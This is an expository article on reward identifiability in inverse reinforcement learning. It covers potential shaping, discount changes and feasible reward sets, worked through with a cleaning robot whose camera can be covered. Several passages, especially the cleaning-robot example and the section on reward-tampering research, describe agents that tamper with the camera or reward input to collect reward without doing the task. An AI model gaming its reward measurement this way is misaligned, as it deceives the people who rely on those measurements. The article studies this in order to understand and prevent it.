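# Reward Identifiability and the Ambiguity Between Outcomes and Their Measurements

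## Two rewards that fit the same training data

Reward identifiability is how precisely data can determine the reward function behind it. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that happens in an environment. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system, called the agent, to maximise the total of those numbers over time. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers infer one from data, such as demonstrations or people's comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. Usually several reward functions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind does not rule any of them out. Some of this ambiguity has no practical effect, because some of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

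An outcome reward depends on the state of affairs the designer wants, such as a clean room. A measurement reward depends on what a sensor, scorer or evaluator reports about that state, such as a camera image in which the room looks clean. As long as the camera shows the room accurately, the two rewards have the same values and fit any data from that period equally well, so they can look interchangeable. Whether they are interchangeable afterwards depends on what the reward is used for and whether the environment stays the same.

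### States, actions and values

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a discount γ between 0 and 1, a reward R(s, a, s') for each transition from state s through action a to next state s', and the dynamics. The dynamics, which some authors call the "transition law", are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The discount makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

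A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the discounted reward to expect from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = average over s' of [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

where the weights in the average are the probabilities in the dynamics. An optimal policy takes, in every state, only actions with the highest Q-value attainable, and V(s) is then that highest value. Ties are common, so a problem can have many optimal policies, but the optimal V and Q are unique.

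Many papers let the reward depend only on the state s and action a. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the limits of this simplification in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing R(s, a, s') with its average over next states leaves all values unchanged, but only under the transition dynamics used to compute that average. The average changes with the dynamics, so any analysis of what a reward means after the environment has changed must keep the next state in the formula.

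### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process by starting from an observed policy and looking for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward from which to build an agent that performs well in some domain. Economists study a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer people's utilities from sequences of decisions.

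To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms use one of three models. In the first, the demonstrator is optimal. In the second, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so better actions are more likely, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer. In the third, the demonstrator follows a maximal causal entropy policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

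Under each of these models, the data only partly determine the reward. For example, every policy is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere, so that reward fits any demonstrator if the observer assumes only that the demonstrator is optimal. Ng and Russell's original remedy was to prefer a reward under which the demonstrator beats every alternative policy by a margin. This rule selects among the candidate rewards but adds no evidence about which one is true.

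This condition, in which even unlimited data of a given kind fit more than one reward function, is called partial identifiability. A noisy demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards, since the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the mistake is, but more than one reward still fits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem, with roots in econometrics, that expert behaviour fixes a reward on states and actions only up to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition for some function Φ of states.

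### A dirty room and a camera

A cleaning robot works in a room with one camera. In state D, the room is dirty and the camera reads it as dirty. In state C, the room is clean and the camera reads it as clean. In state T, the room is dirty, but the camera is covered and reads it as clean. States C and T are absorbing, meaning no action leads out of them. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot starts in D.

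The sensor channel is the probability of each reading given each outcome. It is perfect in D and C but fails completely in T, where a dirty room reads as clean with probability 1.

The robot has three actions. During training, "clean" turns a dirty room into a clean one with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in state D. The other two actions, "cover" and "wait", change nothing during training. "Cover" may fail because the camera hangs too high for the robot to reach. The outcome reward is 1 for each arrival in a clean room, and the measurement reward is 1 for each clean reading. Staying in the same state for a step counts as arriving there again.

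| State | Room | Camera reading | Outcome reward on arrival | Measurement reward on arrival | Training value, outcome reward | Training value, measurement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | dirty | dirty | 0 | 0 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| C | clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| T | dirty | clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The value of C is the sum computed above: a reward of 1 on every step for ever, so V(C) = 10 under either reward. For D, suppose the robot cleans. With probability 0.8 it receives 1 and lands in C, which makes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With probability 0.2 it receives nothing and is still in D, one step later, which makes 0.9 × V(D). Hence

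V(D) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(D) = 8 + 0.18 V(D)

and V(D) = 8/0.82, about 9.76. Waiting for one step and cleaning afterwards yields 0.9 × 9.76, about 8.78, and so does a futile attempt to cover the camera. Cleaning is the only optimal action in D. At no point did the calculation need to know which reward was in force, because the two differ only on arrival in T and no action in training leads from D to T.

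The value of T is 0 if clean rooms count and 10 if clean readings count, but this difference can't be seen in behaviour. All three actions have the same effect in T, so they are tied there under both rewards, and the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies in all three states.

A fallible robot's behaviour would also fail to distinguish the two rewards. Under either reward, a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 would choose "clean" in D about 57 per cent of the time and each of the other actions about 21.5 per cent of the time, and it would choose at random in C and T. Years of footage would pin down these percentages very precisely without showing which reward the robot has.

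Deleting the state T removes the ambiguity from the notation but leaves the camera as easy to fool as before. Skalse and Abate assume, for mathematical convenience, that every state is reachable, and they point out that unreachable states can be deleted. Without T, the outcome reward and the measurement reward are the same function on D and C. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, raises a related worry about omitted states: a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model left out. It also warns that "formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence", since two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward means something different in each.

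### Harmless for a given use

Being unable to tell two rewards apart is not in itself a problem. Skalse and colleagues give a condition for when it becomes one. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data the observer sees, such as the demonstrator's policy. Let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the observer wants to compute with it. Write R* for the true reward. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for the use g if

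f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*)

for all rewards R' and R*. In words, every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for that use. Nothing is harmless in general, then, only harmless for something.

The condition is not specific to sensors, so its consequences for the dirty room have to be derived. Suppose the data are the behaviour of a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. This rules out the zero reward, because a demonstrator who never waits in D shows that waiting there is worse. If the learned reward is then used to compute an optimal policy for the same room under the same dynamics, f and g are in effect the same function, so the condition holds automatically. The designer can pick either reward and the robot will clean. Skalse and Abate conclude that, for all three standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the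 learned reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it.

Suppose instead that the building's manager wants to know how bad it would be if a ladder fell and blocked the camera, and uses the learned reward to compute V(T) as the answer. One candidate reward gives 0 and the other gives 10, the highest value in the problem. The data and the two rewards are the same as before, but the ambiguity is harmful for this use. The same doubt arises if the learned reward is used under different dynamics, for example to find a policy for a second building where the camera hangs within reach. Skalse and Abate find no guarantee that a learned reward will carry over in such cases.

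Even ambiguities usually considered harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, are harmless only in some uses. In the dirty room, where the process never ends, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every value and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that constant shifts are harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise under control. If the episode stopped at the first clean room, a robot that always cleans would expect 1.8/0.82, about 2.2, while one that waits forever would collect 10, so the shift would change the optimal policy from cleaning to waiting.

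If the data fail the condition, a better algorithm cannot identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits the ambiguity, so no later processing of the demonstrator's policy can resolve an ambiguity already present in it. The condition also describes a best case, because it assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, and human demonstrators are seldom exactly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

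### Who is inferring what

Two inference problems have similar descriptions, and people often confuse them when arguing about outcomes and measurements. In the problem discussed so far, an observer tries to infer from an agent's or a person's behaviour which reward they are pursuing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an everyday example in which Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

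Marklund and colleagues prove, for one three-state example, that a small error in the learned reward can lead to the worst possible average reward. The example has a state where the agent can idle without penalty, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward that the agent can reach only through the stepping stone and cannot revisit often. Suppose the learned reward includes even a little of the stepping stone's value as a route to the goal. If the goal is rare enough and its reward is large enough, an agent that maximises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever and earns −1 per step. They leave a general version of the theorem to future work. Their ambiguity is related to the one about cameras but differs from it, because vegetables are a cause of health, whereas a camera reading is an effect of the clean room. In both cases, the data contain the two things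 together, and the observer has to decide which one the person wanted.

In the other inference problem, a learner receives a reward signal and has to work out what it stands for, using the signal itself and whatever else the learner perceives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that textbooks describe this differently. In some, the reward signal and the reward function are identical. In others, the signal carries limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true reward function", which defines the designers' actual goals.

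In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised learner whose designers send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The learner may conclude that the designers were satisfied by the reward being sent, and in the paper's analysis no observation can refute that conclusion.

In the dirty room, the observer's problem and the robot's problem look alike during training. The observer sees the robot clean, and the robot receives a 1 whenever the room is clean and the camera registers it as clean. The problems differ in what a new situation could teach. If the camera were within reach, the observer might learn something from whether the robot cleaned the room or covered the lens. If the robot covered the lens, it would receive another 1 from the camera. The measurement hypothesis predicts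 that reward, but someone who holds the outcome hypothesis could attribute it to a faulty camera.

### The distinction in work on reward tampering

The contrast between outcomes and measurements predates its treatment as a question of identifiability. It comes largely from research on reward tampering, the study of when an agent has reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) modelled reward signals that can be corrupt. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguished the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

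They distinguished two ways an agent can make these diverge. It can tamper with the implemented reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes it, or it can tamper with the function's input. In their illustration, an agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area, and it can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It collects the most observed reward by covering its whole field of view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. State T, the dirty room with a covered camera, is an example of input tampering.

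Everitt and colleagues examine one remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, that computes the reward from the agent's belief about the underlying state instead of from the latest observation. This is an attempt to turn a measurement reward back into an outcome reward. They say it can work only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

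This research on tampering mostly takes the reward process as given and studies what an agent that maximises observed reward would do. Identifiability is the prior question of which reward the data support. One observation from the tampering work is needed here too. Everitt and colleagues point out that putting a picture in front of a camera changes how the reading depends on the features that matter for the task, but not how it depends on the full state of the world, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. With T listed as a state of its own, the outcome reward and the measurement reward are therefore both ordinary functions of the transition, and so is their difference, which is 1 on every transition into T and 0 on all others.

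## Testing whether the difference is potential shaping

The same behavior is optimal under the outcome reward and the measurement reward in the training room. Whether this holds under other dynamics depends on how the two rewards differ. If the measurement reward minus the outcome reward is a potential-shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the two have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. The test is therefore to subtract the outcome reward from the measurement reward and check whether the difference can be written in this form for some function Φ of the state.

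Potential shaping began as a way to stop extra rewards from encouraging the wrong behaviour. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a hard task may never find it, so designers add small rewards along the way. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards its goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

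Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short line of positions and no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. The fix is to give each position a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, and to replace the bonus with the change in potential. A step back then loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, states the general idea that, without discounting, the additions around any closed loop must sum to zero.

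### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, for a discount γ below 1, this repair always works and no other function F(s, a, s') added to a base reward R is safe in general.

- If some Φ satisfies F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every transition, then R and R + F have exactly the same optimal policies, for all dynamics and all base rewards R.
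- If no such Φ exists, then there are some dynamics and some base reward R for which R and R + F have different optimal policies.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the first half to Porteus, who established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. The second half was new in 1999.

If the difference passes the test, it is guaranteed to cause no problems in any environment with these states and actions, but a failed test shows only that it causes problems in at least one, possibly with a base reward nobody cares about. A failed test therefore doesn't settle whether the particular deployment is one of the bad cases.

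### Why shaping never changes the best policy

Consider an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first n steps, the shaping term adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to its discounted total. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. Only the ends survive:

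γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the first term vanishes if Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The result holds for any transition probabilities because the calculation doesn't use them.

The same sum works from any state, so shaping changes V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). As Klassen notes, these identities hold for every policy, including bad ones. A policy whose value is 0.5 below the optimum is still 0.5 below it after shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

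If an agent stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in its return and depends on the state in which it stops, so Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in terminal states. This requirement also explains the problem with constant shifts described above. If the process never ends, adding 1 to every reward is shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. If the episode ends at the first clean room, Φ(C) has to be 0, and the shaping term for the step from D to C becomes 10. The shift adds only 1 there, so it is no longer shaping.

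Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable without changing which policies are optimal under any dynamics. Suppose a designer shapes the outcome reward in the training room with Φ equal to the optimal value function, which is 9.76 in D and 10 in C. A successful cleaning now earns 1 + 9 − 9.76 = 0.24, a step that leaves the room dirty earns −0.98, and a step spent in a clean room earns 0. Few people would read those numbers as a reward for clean rooms. Numerical similarity between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to whether one can replace the other.

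### Why nothing else is safe

The other half of the theorem uses a base reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal. If an addition F preserves optimal policies, they must all remain optimal when it is added. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that, for given dynamics, this one case determines whether F preserves optimal policies for every base reward. If every policy earns the same total from F alone, adding F to any other reward changes every policy's total by the same amount. If some policy earns less than another from F alone, it is no longer optimal once F is added to the zero reward, so F does not preserve optimal policies.

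Now suppose that two infinite paths from the same state collect different discounted totals of F. Choose dynamics that let the agent follow either path with certainty. With a base reward of zero it had no reason to prefer one, and after the addition it does. A safe F must therefore give the same total along every path from a given state s. Call that total −Φ(s). A path that begins with a transition from s to s' collects F(s, a, s') at once and γ times the total from s' afterwards, so

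−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

and moving one term across gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The only additions that pass are shaping terms, and Φ is simply what F pays from each state onwards, with the sign reversed.

The argument depends on the freedom to choose the dynamics. Ng and colleagues' version allows every conceivable transition, as though the agent might jump from any state to any other, but most designers can rule some transitions out. Someone who builds a robot for a grid of corridors may not know where the walls are but does know that the robot cannot jump between distant cells. Jenner and colleagues represent such knowledge as a list of allowed transitions. They prove that shaping is still the only safe addition if, whenever the list allows moves from s to two different states, it allows them under two different actions, so that the agent could have control over where it goes.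 The potential then has to match F only on the listed transitions.

According to Skalse and Abate, two rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all probability distributions over trajectories the same way, not just those produced by policies, exactly when R₂ equals a positive constant times R₁ plus a potential-shaping term. The starting state must be fixed, because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return and could otherwise change how trajectories with different starting states are ranked.

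In outline, the reason is a standard fact about expected utility, that two scoring rules rank all gambles the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if R₁ and R₂ rank all gambles over trajectories from one start the same way, then R₂ minus some positive multiple of R₁ has the same total along every path from that start. By the argument above, this difference is a shaping term.

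Here "all" covers even distributions over trajectories that the present dynamics rule out, because Skalse and Abate count any infinite sequence of states and actions as a trajectory. A ranking of policies in one fixed environment involves far fewer distributions, so rewards that produce the same ranking may also differ by next-state redistribution, which changes rewards across possible next states without changing their average.

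### Applying the test to the camera

The theorem is about reward functions in general, so its consequences for a camera have to be derived. Both rewards in the dirty room depend only on the state in which the robot arrives, and so does their difference. Write d(s') for the measurement reward minus the outcome reward. If d is a shaping term on all transitions, then

d(s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every pair of states s and s'. Hold s' fixed and vary s. The left side does not move, so Φ(s) must be the same number k in every state, and d(s') = γk − k, which is the same for every s'. A difference that depends only on the next state is therefore a shaping term on all transitions only if it is constant.

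In the dirty room, d is 0 on arrival in C and 1 on arrival in T. Since d is not constant, the measurement reward fails the test.

Multiplying the outcome reward by a positive constant c before subtracting it doesn't turn the difference into potential shaping. The difference is then 0 on arrival in D, 1 − c in C and 1 in T, and no value of c makes those three numbers equal.

We can also see the failure without looking for a potential, by comparing pairs of two-step paths that share a start and an end, as Jenner and colleagues do. A shaping term gives the same reward along both paths, because that reward depends only on the endpoints. The difference d gives 1 along D → T → D and 0 along D → C → D, so d is not shaping. This comparison ignores, for now, whether any robot could follow these paths.

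The result changes if the test covers only transitions that can happen in training. With D, C and T as before, there are four: D to D, D to C, C to C and T to T. The table compares d with a shaping term on every transition, using Φ(T) = −10 and Φ(D) = Φ(C) = 0.

| Transition | Possible in training? | Measurement minus outcome | Shaping term, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → D | yes | 0 | 0 |
| D → C | yes | 0 | 0 |
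| C → C | yes | 0 | 0 |
| T → T | yes | 1 | −9 + 10 = 1 |
| D → T | no | 1 | −9 |
| C → T | no | 1 | −9 |
| C → D | no | 0 | 0 |
| T → D | no | 0 | 10 |
| T → C | no | 0 | 10 |

The match is exact on the four possible transitions. In training, the measurement reward is therefore the outcome reward plus potential shaping, which is why the two gave the same optimal policies. The potential also explains why they give different values for V(T). Shaping changes the value of a state by −Φ, and −Φ(T) is 10, which is the difference between the two answers the building's manager would get.

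No other potential would fit the remaining transitions better. The difference in reward is 0 when the robot stays in D or C, so Φ(D) and Φ(C) must both be 0. The difference is 1 when it stays in T, so Φ(T) must be −10. These three transitions determine the potential, which gives the wrong difference for every move into or out of T.

Comparing the measurement reward with a harmless variant helps interpret the mismatches. The variant would give 1 for each further step under a covered camera, −9 for entering that state from D or C, and 10 for uncovering the lens. From D, the entry penalty and the discounted later rewards sum to −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so covering the lens would gain nothing. The actual measurement reward gives 1 on entry and nothing extra for uncovering the lens. No transitions into or out of T appear in the training data, so the data can't distinguish the two rewards.

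Combined with Jenner and colleagues' list of allowed transitions, this gives a more useful result than pass or fail. Suppose the brushes wear out and "clean" succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. This changes the dynamics, but the same four transitions are possible. The difference is still a shaping term on those transitions, so the outcome and measurement rewards still have the same optimal policies. The same holds for any dynamics built from those four transitions.

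Now suppose "cover" can lead from D to T. The robot has a separate action for each destination, so the condition for the converse holds, and the difference is no longer safe on the longer list. An ordinary base reward is enough to show the harm. If covering works, it is worth 10 from D under the measurement reward and 0 under the outcome reward.

So a designer who wants to replace one of these rewards with the other needs to know whether the agent can move between T and the other states during deployment. A precise estimate of how often cleaning succeeds would not help with that.

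### A changed discount

Shaping is harmless under all dynamics, but γ appears in its formula, and the terms cancel only if the agent uses the same γ. Suppose an observer learns a reward at discount γ₁ and somebody then optimises it at γ₂. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is proper shaping for the new discount, so it does not change which policies are optimal. The remaining term is an ordinary reward for arriving in s', and it can have any size and either sign because Φ can be any function.

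In the dirty room example, a reward shaped for one discount can make the robot behave wrongly at another. Suppose we shape the outcome reward with Φ(C) = 20 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, moving from D to C gives a reward of 1 + 18 = 19, and each further step in C gives 1 + 18 − 20 = −1. Arriving in C is worth 19 + 0.9 × (−10) = 10, the same as under the unshaped reward, so the robot cleans. If a robot with γ = 0.99 gets this same reward, an endless stream of −1 is worth −100, and arriving in C is worth 19 − 99 = −80. This robot leaves the room dirty, although at its discount arriving in C is worth 100 under the unshaped reward.

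Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. If the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping at γ₁, then at any other discount factor γ₂, some rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies. The result covers all three standard behavioural models, and the only exception is an environment where actions do not affect where the agent goes.

A second theorem uses a measure of distance between rewards that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. Whatever the demonstrator does, some pairs of rewards that fit its behaviour are at distance 1 under the new discount, however small the change from γ₁ to γ₂. A nearly correct discount therefore need not give a nearly correct reward, though Skalse and Abate remark that one might have expected it to. In the formula above, for example, if the discount rises from 0.9 to only 0.91, the leftover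 is −0.01 × Φ(s'), and any Φ(C) above 100 is enough to make a clean room unattractive.

That theorem describes the worst case over all potentials, but a bound on Φ limits the error. If |Φ| never exceeds B, the leftover is at most |γ₁ − γ₂| × B per step, and the total error is at most |γ₁ − γ₂| × B/(1 − γ₂). For the patient robot, this bound is 0.09 × 20/0.01 = 180, which is exactly the difference between 100 and −80. A designer who can argue that the learned reward contains no large potential has some protection, but demonstrations alone don't show this.

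In the training room, setting Φ(T) = −1/(1 − γ) makes the difference between the unmodified outcome and measurement rewards a shaping term on the four possible transitions. This works at any γ, so changing the discount does not cause a problem for these two rewards. It can cause a problem for a learned reward that contains a shaping term computed with the old discount.

### Shaping stored on states and actions

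Shaping can also do harm when the discount stays the same, if an algorithm stores one reward for each state and action. The shaping term then appears only as an average over next states. The formula in *Reward Shaping*, adapted to a discount, is

stored reward(s, a) = true reward(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ(s')) − Φ(s),

where the average uses the dynamics in force at the time. Like any reward averaged in this way, it is reliable only under those dynamics, because the number stays attached to the action when the action starts to lead somewhere else.

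A small example, separate from the room, has a state s with two actions, a and b. In training, a leads to the absorbing state x and b leads to the absorbing state y. The true reward is 0 for a, 1 for b, and 0 for everything afterwards, so b is better by 1. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(x) = 10, and Φ = 0 for every other state.

The stored reward for a is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and for b it is 1. Each step in x has a stored reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, for a discounted total of −10, and each step in y has a stored reward of 0. With the training dynamics, a is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 and b is worth 1, which are the correct values. Then the destinations swap, so a leads to y and b leads to x.

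| Action | True value, before and after | Stored reward in s | Stored-reward value in training | Stored-reward value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 |

An agent that optimises the stored reward now chooses a, because a's total stored reward is 17 higher than b's. Under the true reward, b is still better by 1, since the true rewards are attached to the actions and the swap did not change them. The stored reward for a still includes a bonus of 9 for going to x, although a no longer leads there. Action b now leads to x and receives the deductions that were meant to offset that bonus, but not the bonus itself.

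When an action's next states change, the remaining error is γ × (old average of Φ − new average of Φ). For action a, this is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9, and for action b, it is 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9. As with the discount, only the size of Φ limits the error.

The swap would have done no harm if the designer had made the shaping term depend on the next state. Action a would get 0 for going to y, and b would get 1 + 9 for going to x and lose 9 there, for a total of 1. But a learner with only the training data cannot tell which form it has recovered. Action a always led to x in that data, so a bonus of 9 for choosing a and a bonus of 9 for reaching x from s fit every observation equally well.

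## What demonstrations, comparisons and returns leave undetermined

In the dirty room, the measurement reward equals the outcome reward plus potential shaping on every transition that can happen in training, so the robot's behaviour fits both rewards. An observer may have other data, such as people's comparisons between two recordings or a total score for each recording. Each kind of data leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined, and whether it can separate the two rewards also depends on whether the camera makes mistakes.

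### All the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a reward R(s) that the agent receives on arriving in state s. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π for the same matrix under the demonstrator's policy π, and I for the identity matrix. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

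(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the discounted total from arriving in each state and following π afterwards. Multiplying it by P_a averages those totals over the states to which a leads, which gives the Q-value of a. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy pays. Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides, which later papers call the feasible set.

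For the dirty room we can work out this region by hand. Let r_D, r_C and r_T be the rewards for arriving in the three states, and suppose the robot always cleans in D. Write W(s) for the total from arriving in s, including the reward for that arrival. Then W(C) = 10r_C, and

W(D) = r_D + 0.9 × [0.8W(C) + 0.2W(D)] = (r_D + 7.2r_C)/0.82.

Cleaning is at least as good as waiting when 0.8W(C) + 0.2W(D) ≥ W(D), or more simply W(C) ≥ W(D). Substituting the two totals gives 8.2r_C ≥ r_D + 7.2r_C, and hence

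r_C ≥ r_D.

States C and T add no further condition, because all actions have the same effect there. No matter how much footage of an optimal robot the observer collects, they learn only that arriving in a clean room is worth at least as much as arriving in a dirty one. This doesn't constrain the reward for T, so the footage is consistent with the outcome reward (0, 1, 0), the measurement reward (0, 1, 1), and even (0, 1, −1000), which heavily penalizes a covered camera.

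Amin and Singh separate ambiguities of this kind by their cause. A constant reward fits every policy, and multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change behaviour in any environment. They call this representational ambiguity and regard it as superficial. Experimental ambiguity arises when a single environment gives the agent no occasion to behave differently under different rewards. Two state rewards can be compared by subtracting each reward's smallest value and dividing by its range. If the results match, the rewards are equivalent in every environment; if not, the ambiguity is experimental. The outcome and measurement rewards already have this form and differ in T, so the ambiguity between them is experimental.

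Later papers describe the feasible set in ways that make its size easier to see. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit formula for problems of fixed length and credits Metelli and colleagues with the version for endless ones. With a discount and a reward on states and actions, the formula is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V(s')) − A(s, a),

where V can be any function of states, and A is 0 for actions the demonstrator takes and 0 or more for all others. The first two terms are the average of a shaping term with Φ = −V. Anyone can therefore produce a reward that fits by choosing a V at will and then choosing penalties for the actions the demonstrator avoids.

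*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each state and action. A reward is a direction in that space, and it fits if no other policy's point lies further along it than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's point is at a corner of the set of possible points, a whole cone of directions fits. The paper requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which removes the freedom to rescale but leaves the rest of the cone. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the definition to demonstrators whose shortfall from the optimum lies between two known bounds, and notes that even knowing such a demonstrator's policy exactly does not identify the reward.

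### Demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions

A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determine exactly how much more for a demonstrator that maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. This demonstrator follows the maximal causal entropy model from the first section, with λ = 1/β.

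For such an agent the optimal value function satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

and the probability of each action is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms in the second equation gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) by its Bellman equation, with f(s, a) as the immediate reward, and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s')).

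An observer with enough footage knows π and the dynamics, so only V is missing. One might hope that only one V is consistent with the policy, but the theorem is that any function v will do. To check this, define f by the formula with an arbitrary v. Then f(s, a) + γ × (average of v(s')) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Inserting this into the equation for the value function gives

λ log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

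because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the value equation for this reward, and Cao and colleagues prove that the equation has no second solution. The arbitrary v is therefore the real value function of an agent with reward f, and that agent follows exactly the policy in the footage.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward. In the dirty room, 9 − 6 = 3 remain, one for each state.

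With λ = 1, an entropy-maximising robot in the training room cleans about 72 per cent of the time when it is in D and chooses each of the other two actions about 14 per cent of the time. It acts at random in C and T. Here are three of the rewards that produce exactly this behaviour.

| Value function chosen for D, C, T | Reward in D for cleaning | Reward in D for covering or waiting | Reward per step in C | Reward per step in T |
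|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.80, 20.99, 10.99 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 19.80, 20.99, 20.99 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.32 | −1.98 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

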